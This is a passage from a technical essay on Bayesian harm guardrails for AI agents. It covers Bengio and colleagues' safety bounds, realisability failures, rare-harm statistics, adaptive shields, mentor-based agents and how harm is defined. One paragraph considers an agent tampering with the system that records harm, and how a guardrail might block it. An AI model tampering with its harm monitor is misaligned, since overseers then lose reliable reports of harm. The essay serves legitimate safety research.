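The posterior average is 0.035, which allows the next crossing, as before. The product rule multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm probability, which gives 0.721 × 0.01 = 0.007 for A, 0.278 × 0.10 = 0.028 for B and 0.0008 × 0.50 = 0.0004 for C. B has the largest product, so the rule uses B's harm probability of 0.10 and rejects the crossing. The plausible set contains A and B but not C, which dropped out at the seventh safe crossing, so the plausible-set rule also gives 0.10 and rejects the crossing. The weak bound is 0.028 ÷ 0.0167, or about 1.7, which is uninformative because it exceeds 1.

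The rules differ more in how long their answers take to change. For each rule, the last column gives the probability, if B is true, of enough consecutive safe crossings to change that rule's answer.

| Rule | Estimate after ten safe crossings | Safe crossings before it allows the next | Probability of that run if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.035 | 6 | 0.53 |
| Product rule | 0.10 | 25 | 0.07 |
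| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 49 | 0.006 |
| Weak bound, δ = 0.05 | above 1 | never | none |

Theory B leaves the plausible set at the 49th safe crossing, when its posterior falls to 0.0093. The estimate then drops abruptly from 0.10 to 0.01 because no theory on the list lies between A and B. The weak bound never allows a crossing, because even when the learner is certain of A, dividing 0.01 by 0.0167 gives 0.6.

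If the ledge kills one climber in ten, a guardrail based on the average has a better than even chance of allowing the crossing after only six observations. This is a strong argument for caution when the prior is little more than a guess. But if A is true, a cautious guardrail keeps blocking the crossing until others have crossed safely 49 times, even though the risk is well under the threshold.

The guarantee limits the risk of each step. Over an episode of T allowed steps, the probability of harm is at most δ + T × C, because either the bound fails at some point, with probability at most δ, or each step adds a risk of at most C. For 25 steps with δ and C both at 0.05, the sum is 1.3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the total at 1%, a designer could set δ to 0.005 and C to 0.0002, but both changes make the guardrail much stricter.

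Neither theorem limits how much the rules can overestimate the risk. If a plausible theory greatly overstates it, the rules will use that theory's estimate. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests both rules in the exploding bandit, alongside the posterior average and a "cheating" guardrail that uses the true theory. Each of the ten arms has a known subset of ten features. Each feature adds either 0 or 1 to the arm's average reward, depending on the hidden vector. The agent picks arms at random, favoring those that look rewarding under its posterior.

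The experimenters set the explosion limit to the average reward of the best arm. The most rewarding arm is therefore also the most dangerous, and half of all pulls on it cause an explosion. An episode ends after an explosion, after 25 steps, or when the guardrail rejects every arm.

The cheating guardrail prevented every death when the threshold was small enough. Its death rate was still moderately high at a threshold of 0.1 because that threshold allows arms with a harm probability of 0.023, and pulling such an arm 25 times causes death with probability 0.44. Average rewards are whole numbers, so an arm's true harm probability can only be 0.5, 0.16, 0.023, 0.0013 and so on.

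Both cautious rules can be much stricter than this at the start. Before the first pull, all 1,024 theories have the same posterior, so the product rule uses a theory that gives the highest harm probability, which is one where every feature of the arm counts. Suppose the limit is 4. An arm with five features, which is typical, then has an average reward of 5 under that theory and a harm probability of 0.84. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail allows only arms with two features or fewer, and more than half of all random sets of ten arms contain no such arm. In those cases the episode ends before any arm is pulled, with no deaths and no reward.

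According to the paper, the product rule has no guarantee here because the data aren't independent and some of the theories are duplicates.

The plausible-set rule depends on α. A smaller α can only add theories to the set, so it can only raise the estimate and block more arms. The agent dies less often, but it has fewer arms to earn from. If α is at most 1/1,024, the set contains every theory at first, and the rule starts out as strict as the product rule. A 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

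The theorem does not apply to the experiment when α is large. With α = 0.1, for example, the set starts with only ten of the 1,024 equally likely theories, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. Bengio and colleagues compared the estimates with the true harm probabilities and found that a large α led the rule to underestimate the harm from dangerous actions, which are the ones a guardrail most needs to catch. One likely reason is that the best arm has an unusually high average reward, while a few theories chosen before much data has come in will mostly assign it an average closer to that of an ordinary arm.

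### When p can take any value

Neither theorem covers the Dirichlet prior, which gives every single value of p a probability of zero. Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for all theories except possibly a set with a total prior probability of zero. Only a theory with a prior probability of zero can be in that set, so any single value of p under a Dirichlet prior could be. The plausible-set theorem doesn't apply because α would have to be smaller than δ × 0, which is zero.

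A learner with a Dirichlet prior loses this particular bound on harm, but it can still learn. Bengio and colleagues mention the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which covers smooth families of theories with finitely many parameters. Under its conditions, the posterior becomes a narrow bell curve around the true value, with a width that shrinks like 1 over the square root of the number of observations.

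Replacing probabilities with densities doesn't fix the product rule, because its answer then depends on how the designer expresses the risk. With prior counts of (1, 1) and ten observed safe crossings of the ledge, the posterior density of p, the probability of harm, is proportional to (1 − p)¹⁰. Multiplying this density by p gives a product that peaks at p = 1/11, or 0.091. If the designer expresses the same beliefs in terms of the log odds of falling, the density gains a factor of p(1 − p) and the peak moves to p = 2/13, or 0.154.

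The fine grid suggested earlier increases the number of safe crossings required before the rule allows another. If the 1,001 multiples of 0.001 from 0 to 1 have equal priors, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05/1,001. With α = 0.00004 and a threshold of 0.05, the rule allows the next crossing only after 157 safe ones in a row, compared with 18 for the posterior mean and 58 for the 95% quantile, both starting from prior counts of (1, 1). A finer grid would come closer to containing the true p, but it would also lower each theory's prior and require an even smaller α. The theorem doesn't determine how fine the grid should be.

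### When the true theory is missing

Realisability is a much stronger requirement than countability. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen when realisability fails, using a fair coin and two theories that give heads probabilities of p and 1 − p, where p is more than one half. The fair theory has a prior of zero. If p = 0.7, every head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 7/3, and every tail divides them by 7/3. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with no drift, and the posterior never settles.

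The learner will also probably come to favour one of the two wrong theories strongly. A difference of six between the numbers of heads and tails is enough for odds of 160 to 1, and after 10,000 tosses the difference is typically about a hundred. There is about a 96% chance that the odds will then be at least 160 to 1 in favour of one of the theories. If tossing continues forever, the learner will alternate infinitely many times between being nearly certain of one theory and nearly certain of the other.

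A designer therefore needs some reason to believe that the true theory is on the list. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected under its rule against LLM-written posts, objects that for a system that acts in the open world, checking realisability means solving the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve. The designer would have to check that the system's theories describe the world well enough wherever harm is possible.

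The objection is right about open-world settings such as a hospital, where nobody can write a list of theories that is sure to include the true one, but it is overstated as a general claim. Having the truth on a list is a weaker requirement than knowing which entry is true. For example, someone who accepts the four-state table can list 1,001 values of p without any idea how dangerous the ledge is, and the bound is then useful.

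One response is to make the list enormous. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024), Bengio suggests using computer programs of any length as hypotheses and halving the prior for each additional bit of description. Such a list should include the correct explanation, or at least the best one people could build from existing theories. Bengio and colleagues explicitly require realisability in their 2026 paper on the Predictor, and they defend the requirement by arguing that natural language, mathematics and code can express every known scientific model.

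This makes realisability more believable but doesn't establish it. Under the 2026 paper's definition, a model is correct only if it reproduces the true probabilities exactly, and the known scientific models are approximations. "The best hypothesis that people could conceive" may also be wrong about the hazard that matters.

The long list also makes the guardrail extremely cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write down, its prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 95% guarantee needs an α below 4 × 10⁻³². A program that agrees with theory A for the first thousand crossings and makes the next one certain death is perhaps a few dozen bits longer than A, so after a thousand safe crossings its posterior is still far above α times the total. It therefore belongs to the plausible set, and the guardrail blocks crossing 1,001. After each further safe crossing, a similar program takes its place. The simple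 table for the ledge excludes such theories because its p never changes. With programs, an α small enough for the guarantee is too small for the agent to do anything.

A real system would approximate the posterior with a neural network, and the approximation could leave out even a theory that is on the list. Bengio argues that wrongly including an implausible theory mostly makes the system too cautious, whereas leaving out a plausible one can make it confidently wrong about harm. Omissions are also harder to find, because sampling from the network reveals theories with too much probability but almost never produces one with almost none. He proposes searching more widely than the network's own samples and making sure that the network covers the theories already in the scientific literature. People would then be exposed mainly to hazards that no human theory predicts.

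Bengio is encouraged that more computing power brings such approximations closer to the exact posterior without new data. The theorems assume the exact posterior. A co-author who introduced his announcement to an online forum agreed that obtaining it is probably the hard part, and described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

### How far the closest theory can be trusted

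*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* states that the bound has no fallback if realisability fails. Its theorems provide none, but for independent draws the law of large numbers provides a partial one. On average, each draw shifts the log odds between two wrong theories towards the one with the smaller relative entropy from the truth. If the list is finite and one theory has a smaller relative entropy from the truth than all the others, its posterior converges to 1. In the coin example, the two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, so neither posterior converges to 1.

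In the ledge example, this fallback sometimes works well enough. Suppose the true p is 0.25 and the list contains only theories A, B and C. Theory B is the closest, so the estimate converges to 0.10. That is less than half the true risk but still above the threshold of 0.05, so the guardrail's decision is correct.

It can also fail badly, because a theory can predict most transitions very well and still be wrong about the few that matter. For example, a world might have a busy path and a ledge that climbers rarely cross. A step along the path leads to Goal with probability 0.80. One transition in 10,000 is a ledge crossing, and half of these crossings are fatal. The learner draws transitions independently and has two theories.

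| Theory | Path leads to Goal | Crossing is fatal | Relative entropy per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Right about the ledge | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.000305 |
| Right about the path | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.000161 |

The theory that is right about the path is closer to the truth, so its posterior converges to 1. After a million transitions, the record contains about a hundred crossings and fifty deaths, but the learner has almost certainly put nearly all its belief in this theory, under which only one crossing in a hundred is fatal. Each death multiplies the odds against the theory by 50, but a million slightly better predictions about the path outweigh the deaths. The average, the product rule and the plausible set (for any α that isn't minuscule) then give a harm probability of about 0.01, and the guardrail allows the crossing.

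Closeness does limit the error for actions that are common in the data. By Pinsker's inequality, if a theory's relative entropy per transition is ε and an action makes up a fraction f of the transitions, the theory's harm probability for that action is off by at most √(ε ÷ (2f)). With an ε of 0.000161, the limit would be 0.022 if crossings made up a sixth of the record. If they made up one in 10,000 transitions, it would be 0.90, which is little help because a probability can't be off by more than 1. There is no such limit for an action that nobody has tried.

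The designer can easily fix the problem in this example by letting theories about the path and theories about the ledge vary separately. The list then includes the combination that is right about both, and the fifty deaths are enough evidence to select it. But the designer has to know which parts of the model might be wrong independently of each other. A guardrail could help by checking the chosen theory against the record for each dangerous action separately, since fifty deaths in a hundred crossings are far too many for a risk of 0.01. That check needs enough observed deaths to reveal the mismatch.

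## What can safe experience fail to reveal?

If fifty of a hundred crossings of a ledge end in death, a theory that predicted safe crossings is wrong. A record without accidents is harder to interpret. The ledge may be safe, nobody may have tried the dangerous action, or people may have tried it too few times to see a rare accident.

### An action nobody has tried

Suppose the ledge also has a "jump" action that no climber has ever attempted. Two theories assign the same probabilities to every other transition. The mild theory, with a prior of 0.9, gives the jump a harm probability of 0.2. The severe theory, with a prior of 0.1, gives it a harm probability of 1.0.

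Each new transition multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. For every "go" and every "cross" that ratio is 1, so after a million transitions the odds of the mild theory over the severe one are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = 9

These are the prior odds, and they will stay at 9 as long as nobody jumps. The odds between any two theories also stay at their prior value if the theories differ only at state-action pairs missing from the record.

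More data therefore can't change any of these estimates:

| Rule | Calculation | Harm estimate for "jump" |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior average | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 | 0.28 |
| Product rule | 0.9 × 0.2 is more than 0.1 × 1.0, so it picks the mild theory | 0.2 |
| Plausible set, α = 0.004 | both theories stay in the set | 1.0 |

If the severe theory is true, the product rule gives a fifth of the real risk, no matter how long the record is. This doesn't contradict the proof for independent draws, because that proof requires data that can distinguish the theories. Under a behaviour policy that never jumps, the mild and severe theories give the same probability to every transition that can occur, so the relative entropy between them is zero.

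Bengio and colleagues' footnote about state-action pairs with zero probability also applies here. A distribution over whole transitions does not define the probability that the jump causes harm, so the figures of 0.2 and 1.0 have to come from stored transition tables.

In this example, the product rule's error can't get much larger. The product for the severe theory is 0.1, so the rule picks the mild theory only if its harm probability is at least 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would still reject the jump. The error is more dangerous when the severe theory has a smaller prior. With priors of 0.99 and 0.01 and harm probabilities of 0.02 and 1.0, the product rule gives 0.02 and the posterior average gives 0.03. With either estimate, the guardrail would allow a jump that is certain death if the severe theory is true.

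The theorem for the plausible set doesn't require the theories to be distinguishable. With the original priors, the severe theory stays in the set for any α up to 0.1. If the severe theory is true, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.005. The estimate of 1.0 is correct in that case, but if the mild theory is true, it remains five times too high.

Bengio and colleagues describe another pair of theories that a record without harm can't distinguish. Under one, H = 1 when harm has occurred, and under the other, H = 1 when the recording system reports harm. As long as the recording system works, both theories make the same predictions and the odds between them stay at their prior value. If it ever fails, the data will favour the second theory, because they consist of what the system recorded. With a small enough α, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the first failure.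 A guardrail could then block the first act of tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

### Rare harm

Trying an action does produce evidence, but it accumulates slowly when harm is rare. With a uniform prior on p, which corresponds to Dirichlet counts of (1, 1), the posterior mean after n safe trials is 1/(n + 2). The probability that p is above some value x is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

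1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.

| Safe trials | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |
| 3,000,000 | 0.33 in a million | 1 in a million |

Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore takes about three million safe trials, or 5.7 years at one trial a minute, day and night. Without the uniform prior, a statistician would reach almost the same limit, because an action with a risk of 3/n has about a 5% chance of getting through n trials without an accident.

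The trials also have to be free of accidents. A single accident raises the upper limit on the risk to about 4.7/n, so the test has to continue to 4.7 million trials. Even an action with a true risk of one in two million, well below the allowed risk, has only a 22% chance of completing three million trials without an accident.

Less extreme thresholds also require many safe trials. A threshold of 0.0002, which limits the total risk over 25 steps to about 0.5%, requires about 15,000 safe trials for each action in each state. If a world has 1,000 state-action pairs and the learner treats them as unrelated, it needs about 15 million trials in total.

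### Sharing evidence between states

Tying the parameters of similar states can save most of this work. Estimating p separately for each of 1,000 ledges, with an upper limit of 0.001 on each, takes 3,000 safe crossings per ledge, or three million in all. If every ledge has the same p, 3,000 safe crossings in total are enough, or three per ledge.

But three crossings can easily fail to reveal a ledge that is more dangerous than the others. Suppose one of the thousand is rotten and kills half the climbers who cross it. All three of its crossings will be safe one time in eight, and the shared model will then give it the same upper limit as the other ledges, 0.001. Even if one of the three climbers dies, the limit rises only to about 0.0016, because the model pools that death with 2,999 safe crossings.

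Shared structure can also provide evidence about an untried action. In the exploding bandit, for example, shared features link the arms, so an agent can work out the average reward of an arm it has never pulled.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker link called local generalisation. An agent can apply what it learned in one state to similar states, but less reliably the further apart the states are. This suits worlds where the exact same state never recurs. However, local generalisation needs a measure of distance that places the rotten ledge far from the sound ones, and a designer would already need to know a good deal about ledges to construct one.

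### When caution blocks the evidence

One safe jump would rule out the severe theory, which gives a safe jump a probability of zero. The plausible set's estimate of the probability of harm would then drop from 1.0 to 0.2. If the mild theory is true, four jumps in five would provide this evidence. But the guardrail blocks the jump as long as the severe theory is plausible, so the evidence that could rule the theory out is never collected.

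Brorholt and colleagues had the same problem with their shield, which can't distinguish an action known to be risky from one with too little data to judge. This matters little if the agent has good alternatives, but a lot if the blocked action is the safest one or the only way to the goal.

The difficulty extends beyond guardrails. Plaut and colleagues illustrate it with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can't tell which is which can't guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can make up for any mistake later, so it can safely try everything. Plaut and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

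A simple way to learn about the actions a shield blocks is to take them occasionally. Brorholt and colleagues' agent chooses randomly from all actions, including blocked ones, on 5% of its steps. If one of the four actions in some state is fatal, each visit to that state carries a risk of 0.05 × 1/4, or 1.25%, from exploration alone, and a stricter shield can't reduce that risk.

Exploration can be more selective. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) run a trained agent many times and draw two boundaries, one strict and one lenient, around the states from which it seems to behave safely. They call the states between the boundaries "tentatively unsafe". A neural network trained on the agent's states then generates more states of this kind, and the agent trains on them. Prashant and Easwaran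 report that this tightens the bounds on the agent's risk far more effectively than random exploration. Programmers can place an agent in any state and let it fail in a simulator, but not on a real ledge.

### Knowing which transitions are possible

A designer may know the transition graph, which lists the possible next states for each action but not their probabilities. If Fall isn't on the list for "jump", the designer knows the one-step risk is zero without anyone having to jump. If Fall is on the list, the risk could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the graph alone can't narrow that range.

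When the graph is unknown, the learner can try to infer it from the data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a shield from a learned model at a chosen level of confidence. One version also learns the graph, but it needs a minimum transition probability as input. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, a learner that tries an action 299 times without reaching Fall can be 95% confident that the action never leads there.

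However, the minimum doesn't help the learner assess an action it hasn't tried, and it rules out rare harm by assumption. If the designer lowers the minimum to one in a million to include rare accidents, the learner again needs about three million trials.

### An experiment with adaptive shields

Brorholt and colleagues combine a known graph with limited exploration. Their agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state. The system counts every transition, and after every 1,000 episodes it turns the counts into a new model and rebuilds the shield from that model.

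They compare three ways of turning counts into a model.

- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation gives each transition a single probability. With their prior weight of 10, each possible result starts with the equivalent of nine imaginary observations. An untried action that could lead to Fall or Start therefore has a harm probability of 0.5, and ten safe trials reduce it only to 9/28, or 0.32.
- Probably approximately correct (PAC) intervals contain the whole true model with a chosen probability, here 90%. They need the most data.
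- Linearly updating intervals (LUI) are the simpler kind described earlier, whose ends move like posterior means, without the PAC guarantee.

All three converge to the true probabilities if the agent keeps making every transition, but a shield tends to prevent this. With an interval, the decision also depends on which end the shield uses. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a "robust" shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an "optimistic" shield uses the lower end and allows it.

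Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments with 202 to 2,000 states, and repeated each run 100 times. The default configuration uses robust LUI intervals and a lookahead of 100 steps. Its final policies performed as follows.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 14.89 | 8.3% |
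| Antlion | Walk around a predator without slipping towards it | 5.27 | 4.4% |
| Sinkholes | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 57.05 | 3.7% |
| Crossroads | Choose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it | 8.27 | 4.0% |

The experiment's two baselines are an agent without a shield, which loses reward for safety violations, and an agent whose shield uses the true transition probabilities. In the gravity environment, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The true-model shield reduced this to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The adaptive shield was about as safe but earned less than half as much, so having to learn the probabilities mainly reduced reward in this environment.

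In the crossroads environment, the unshielded agent earned 9.57, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. The penalty for violations didn't deter it, because rewards came more often than penalties. In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as the true-model shield.

Pessimistic estimates didn't always produce safer policies. In the aircraft environment, the agent first finds an imperfect route. Its repeated visits narrow the intervals along that route, so the route looks safer than places the agent has hardly seen. A robust shield then keeps the agent on it, even if an unexplored route is safer. An optimistic shield lets the agent try other routes until experience shows that they are dangerous.

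The timing of updates also mattered, but its effect differed between the aircraft and gravity cases. When the system rebuilt the aircraft shield every 250 episodes, 12.9% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% when it waited 2,000 episodes. The same explanation would fit this result, since an early update relies on very little data. Gravity showed the opposite pattern, with 0.0% of episodes unsafe at 250 and 8.2% at 2,000. Brorholt and colleagues conclude that no single interval is best everywhere.

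They also tested exploration that stays within the shield. The agent tended to stop trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in antlion and gravity the restriction kept the agent from discovering better ones. In one antlion run with MAP estimates, the agent hardly left the area around its starting point in 10,000 episodes, probably because the strong prior made untried actions look dangerous for a long time.

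The lookahead had its largest effect in crossroads, an environment the researchers designed to illustrate deferred risk. The agent chooses a road at the start and then follows it for 100 steps. On the more rewarding road, it may slip into an unsafe state at any step.

| Lookahead (steps) | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
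| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the agent prefers the more rewarding but less safe road and gets the same results as the agent without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps or more, none of its episodes are unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues didn't test values between 75 and 100. In gravity, by contrast, each increase in the lookahead added some safety and reduced reward somewhat.

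### Asking a mentor

A mentor can provide the evidence that a cautious agent won't collect for itself. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) design an idealised Bayesian agent that relies on a mentor. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. This is similar to using the plausible set, except that the worst case is defined by low reward instead of harm.

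At each step, the agent may let the mentor, who can be a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the action. To decide, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and computes the reward it would expect from following the mentor. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses. The mentor also chooses whenever the worst-case reward is zero.

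Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking falls to zero. They also prove that if an event has never happened and isn't too complex for the agent's models to detect, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it, though the mentor might. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

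In the proof of the safety result, the fixed odds from the jump example become an advantage. For any event that hasn't happened, the agent's models include a copy of the true model that matches it until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation before the event can distinguish the two, so their relative odds stay fixed until then. If β is close enough to 1, the copy always remains among the models the agent considers. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. If the mentor causes the event and the rewards continue, this refutes the copy.

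The probability that the safety result fails is at most

(1 − β) ÷ (c × w)

where w is the prior of the true model and c is the copy's prior as a fraction of w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, keeping this below 5% requires β to be above 0.999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest beginning with a long period in which the mentor makes every choice, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

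They warn against relying on a mentor who only watches and intervenes. Such a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. Demonstrations avoid this problem, but a mentor who doesn't know the mountain runs the same risk on the first jump as the agent would, and nobody can demonstrate three million jumps. The mentor's choices may be more informative than their outcomes. If the learner knows that the mentor would never make a fatal jump, the mentor's decision to jump refutes the severe theory before the mentor lands. This inference is dangerous if the learner is wrong about the mentor.

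The guarantees about performance and asking hold only in the limit, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of models. Cohen and Hutter also point out that in fully general worlds, traps make it impossible to bound how much reward an agent will lose while it learns.

Later work obtains such bounds by making stronger assumptions. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that in general an algorithm either constantly asks a mentor for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But the agent can ask less and less often if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn if catastrophes were impossible.

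The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent asks the mentor for help when the current state is unlike any it has experienced, and uses local generalisation in familiar states. Over T steps, both the number of requests and the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor grow more slowly than T. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states and weakened in proportion to that number, while this one allows infinitely many.

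If measuring similarity takes d dimensions, the bound on the total shortfall grows like T to the power (2d + 1)/(2d + 2). Halving the bound on the average shortfall per step therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

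## Can harm be read off a single state?

So far, every harm probability has come from labels on states. Fall is harmful and Start isn't, however the agent got there. This relies on an assumption in the MDP illustration of Bengio and colleagues: given the state, harm is independent of all other variables. In symbols,

P(H = 1 | s', s, a, τ, earlier path) = P_harm(H = 1 | s')

If we know that the agent has just arrived at Start, learning its last action, its route or the true value of p won't improve our estimate of whether harm has occurred.

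Under this assumption, the learner estimates the transition probabilities, and someone else, who needn't know them, decides which states are harmful. If a rescue team later decides that being stranded should count as harm, the designer changes one label and the posterior over p stays the same. Labeling states also takes fewer labels than labeling transitions. A world with ten million states, four actions per state and three possible results per action needs ten million labels for its states, but would need 120 million for its transitions.

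The safety bounds don't need this assumption, so a designer who drops it loses the simple division of labour but keeps the bounds.

### Harm that builds up

Suppose the ledge runs past a volcanic vent, and every visit exposes the climber to one unit of toxic gas. One unit does no damage, but two units poison the climber. The state is Ledge on both the first visit and the second, so labelling it 0 (no harm) misses every poisoning, and labelling it 1 (harm) counts every first visit as harm.

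The remedy is to add the dose to the state. Model checkers do this with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of memory states that updates its memory each time the agent enters a state. Here the memory is the dose q, which starts at 0 and increases by one whenever the agent enters a state marked "gas". Ledge is the only state with that mark.

Hau and Abate define the product of an MDP and an automaton, in which each state is a pair (s, q). A move from (s, q) to (s', q') has probability P(s' | s, a) if q' is the automaton's next memory state after it reads the marks on s', and 0 otherwise. For the ledge, the product looks like this:

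| State and dose | Action | Next state and dose | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 0 | go | Goal, 0 | 0.8 |
| Start, 0 | go | Ledge, 1 | 0.2 |
| Ledge, 1 | cross | Fall, 1 | p |
| Ledge, 1 | cross | Start, 1 | 1 − p |
| Start, 1 | go | Goal, 1 | 0.8 |
| Start, 1 | go | Ledge, 2 | 0.2 |

The harmful pairs are those with Fall or a dose of 2. The one-step harm probability of "go" at Start is now 0 for a climber with no exposure and 0.2 for one who has already had a unit of gas. Under theory B (p = 0.10), a climber with no exposure has a harm probability of 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.056 over an unlimited horizon, compared with 0.0244 for falls alone.

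Adding the dose or other history to the state makes the state space larger. Four states and three doses make twelve pairs, although the agent can reach only seven of them if harm ends the run. A dose that runs from 0 to 100 would turn ten million states into about a billion, more than PRISM can normally handle on a typical PC. Recording which of 20 rooms the agent has visited multiplies the number of states by about a million. Hau and Abate limit this growth by creating pairs only when the agent or its planner reaches them.

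The memory doesn't require more data if the designer knows the automaton, because p is the same at every dose and the pairs can share one estimate of it.

One of Hau and Abate's experiments shows how much worse a planner can do without this memory. Their agent had to reach three targets in order on the slippery grid. After the same amount of training, it succeeded in 99.81% of tests when the planning included the automaton's state, but in only 7.84% with the standard planner, which leaves that state out. The task was to reach goals, not to avoid harm, but a guardrail that doesn't track the dose has the same defect.

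The designer also has to know in advance what needs to be remembered. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, consists of tasks in which neither the request nor any single screen is harmful, but the combination is. Each task puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on different pages. One page might list a guest's allergy, another the ingredients of a dish, and a third who has ordered what. No label on the current screen can capture this harm. Remembering three yes-or-no facts would be enough, but only if the designer had thought of this hazard. A general assistant faces too many such combinations for anyone to list.

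### Harm in the act itself

Some people think certain actions are harmful whatever they lead to. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) mention a person who promises to water a neighbour's plants and then doesn't. Suppose it rains that night. The plants are healthy in the morning either way, so "water" and "stay home" lead to the same state. If breaking a promise is itself a harm, no single label on that state is correct for both actions.

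The next state therefore has to record the action. A designer could add a flag, "promise broken", which "stay home" sets to 1 when a promise is outstanding. The state also has to record the promise, since it is part of the history. An automaton like the one for gas can't set the flag by itself, because it reads the marks on states, not actions. To cover every rule about actions, the designer could store the whole last transition, which would turn the ten million states of the earlier example into about 120 million.

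Labeling transitions with P_harm(H = 1 | s, a, s') is often simpler than changing the states. The guardrail already knows s and a, so the calculation hardly changes. If breaking the promise is always harmful, the harm probability of "stay home" is 1 under every theory, so there is nothing to learn and a list of forbidden actions would work just as well. The estimate becomes useful when keeping the promise depends partly on chance, as with a promise to be home by dark.

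*Owner-Harm* (2026) defines harm by an AI agent to its owner, meaning whoever deploys it. The owner is harmed if the final state is worth less to them than the initial state and one of the agent's actions caused the change. Under this definition, a final state worth 5 is harmful if the agent caused a drop from 8, but not if the initial state was worth 3. If the state also records the initial value, this comparison can be made from the final state alone. But comparing before and after can mislead when the value would have changed anyway. A patient may be worse off after an operation than before it, yet much better off than without it.

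### Harm as being made worse off

Under the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula and illustrates it with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients.

| Choice | Patients who die | Patients who die but would have lived untreated |
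|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% |
| Treatment 1 (cures 60%, does nothing for 40%) | 20% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 (cures 80%, kills 20%) | 20% | 10% |

Everyone who dies after Treatment 1 would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment, so doctors prefer Treatment 1. The end state, death, is the same under both treatments, but only the deaths of patients who would have recovered without Treatment 2 count as harm.

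If death is labelled as harm, each treatment has a harm probability of 0.2. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.05 would block both and leave the patient with a 50% chance of dying.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action, here no treatment. Let y be the patient's outcome under the chosen action, y* the outcome the same patient would have had under the default, and U the value of an outcome to the patient. The expected harm is

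sum over y and y* of P(y, y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

With a value of 1 for survival and 0 for death, this gives 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2.

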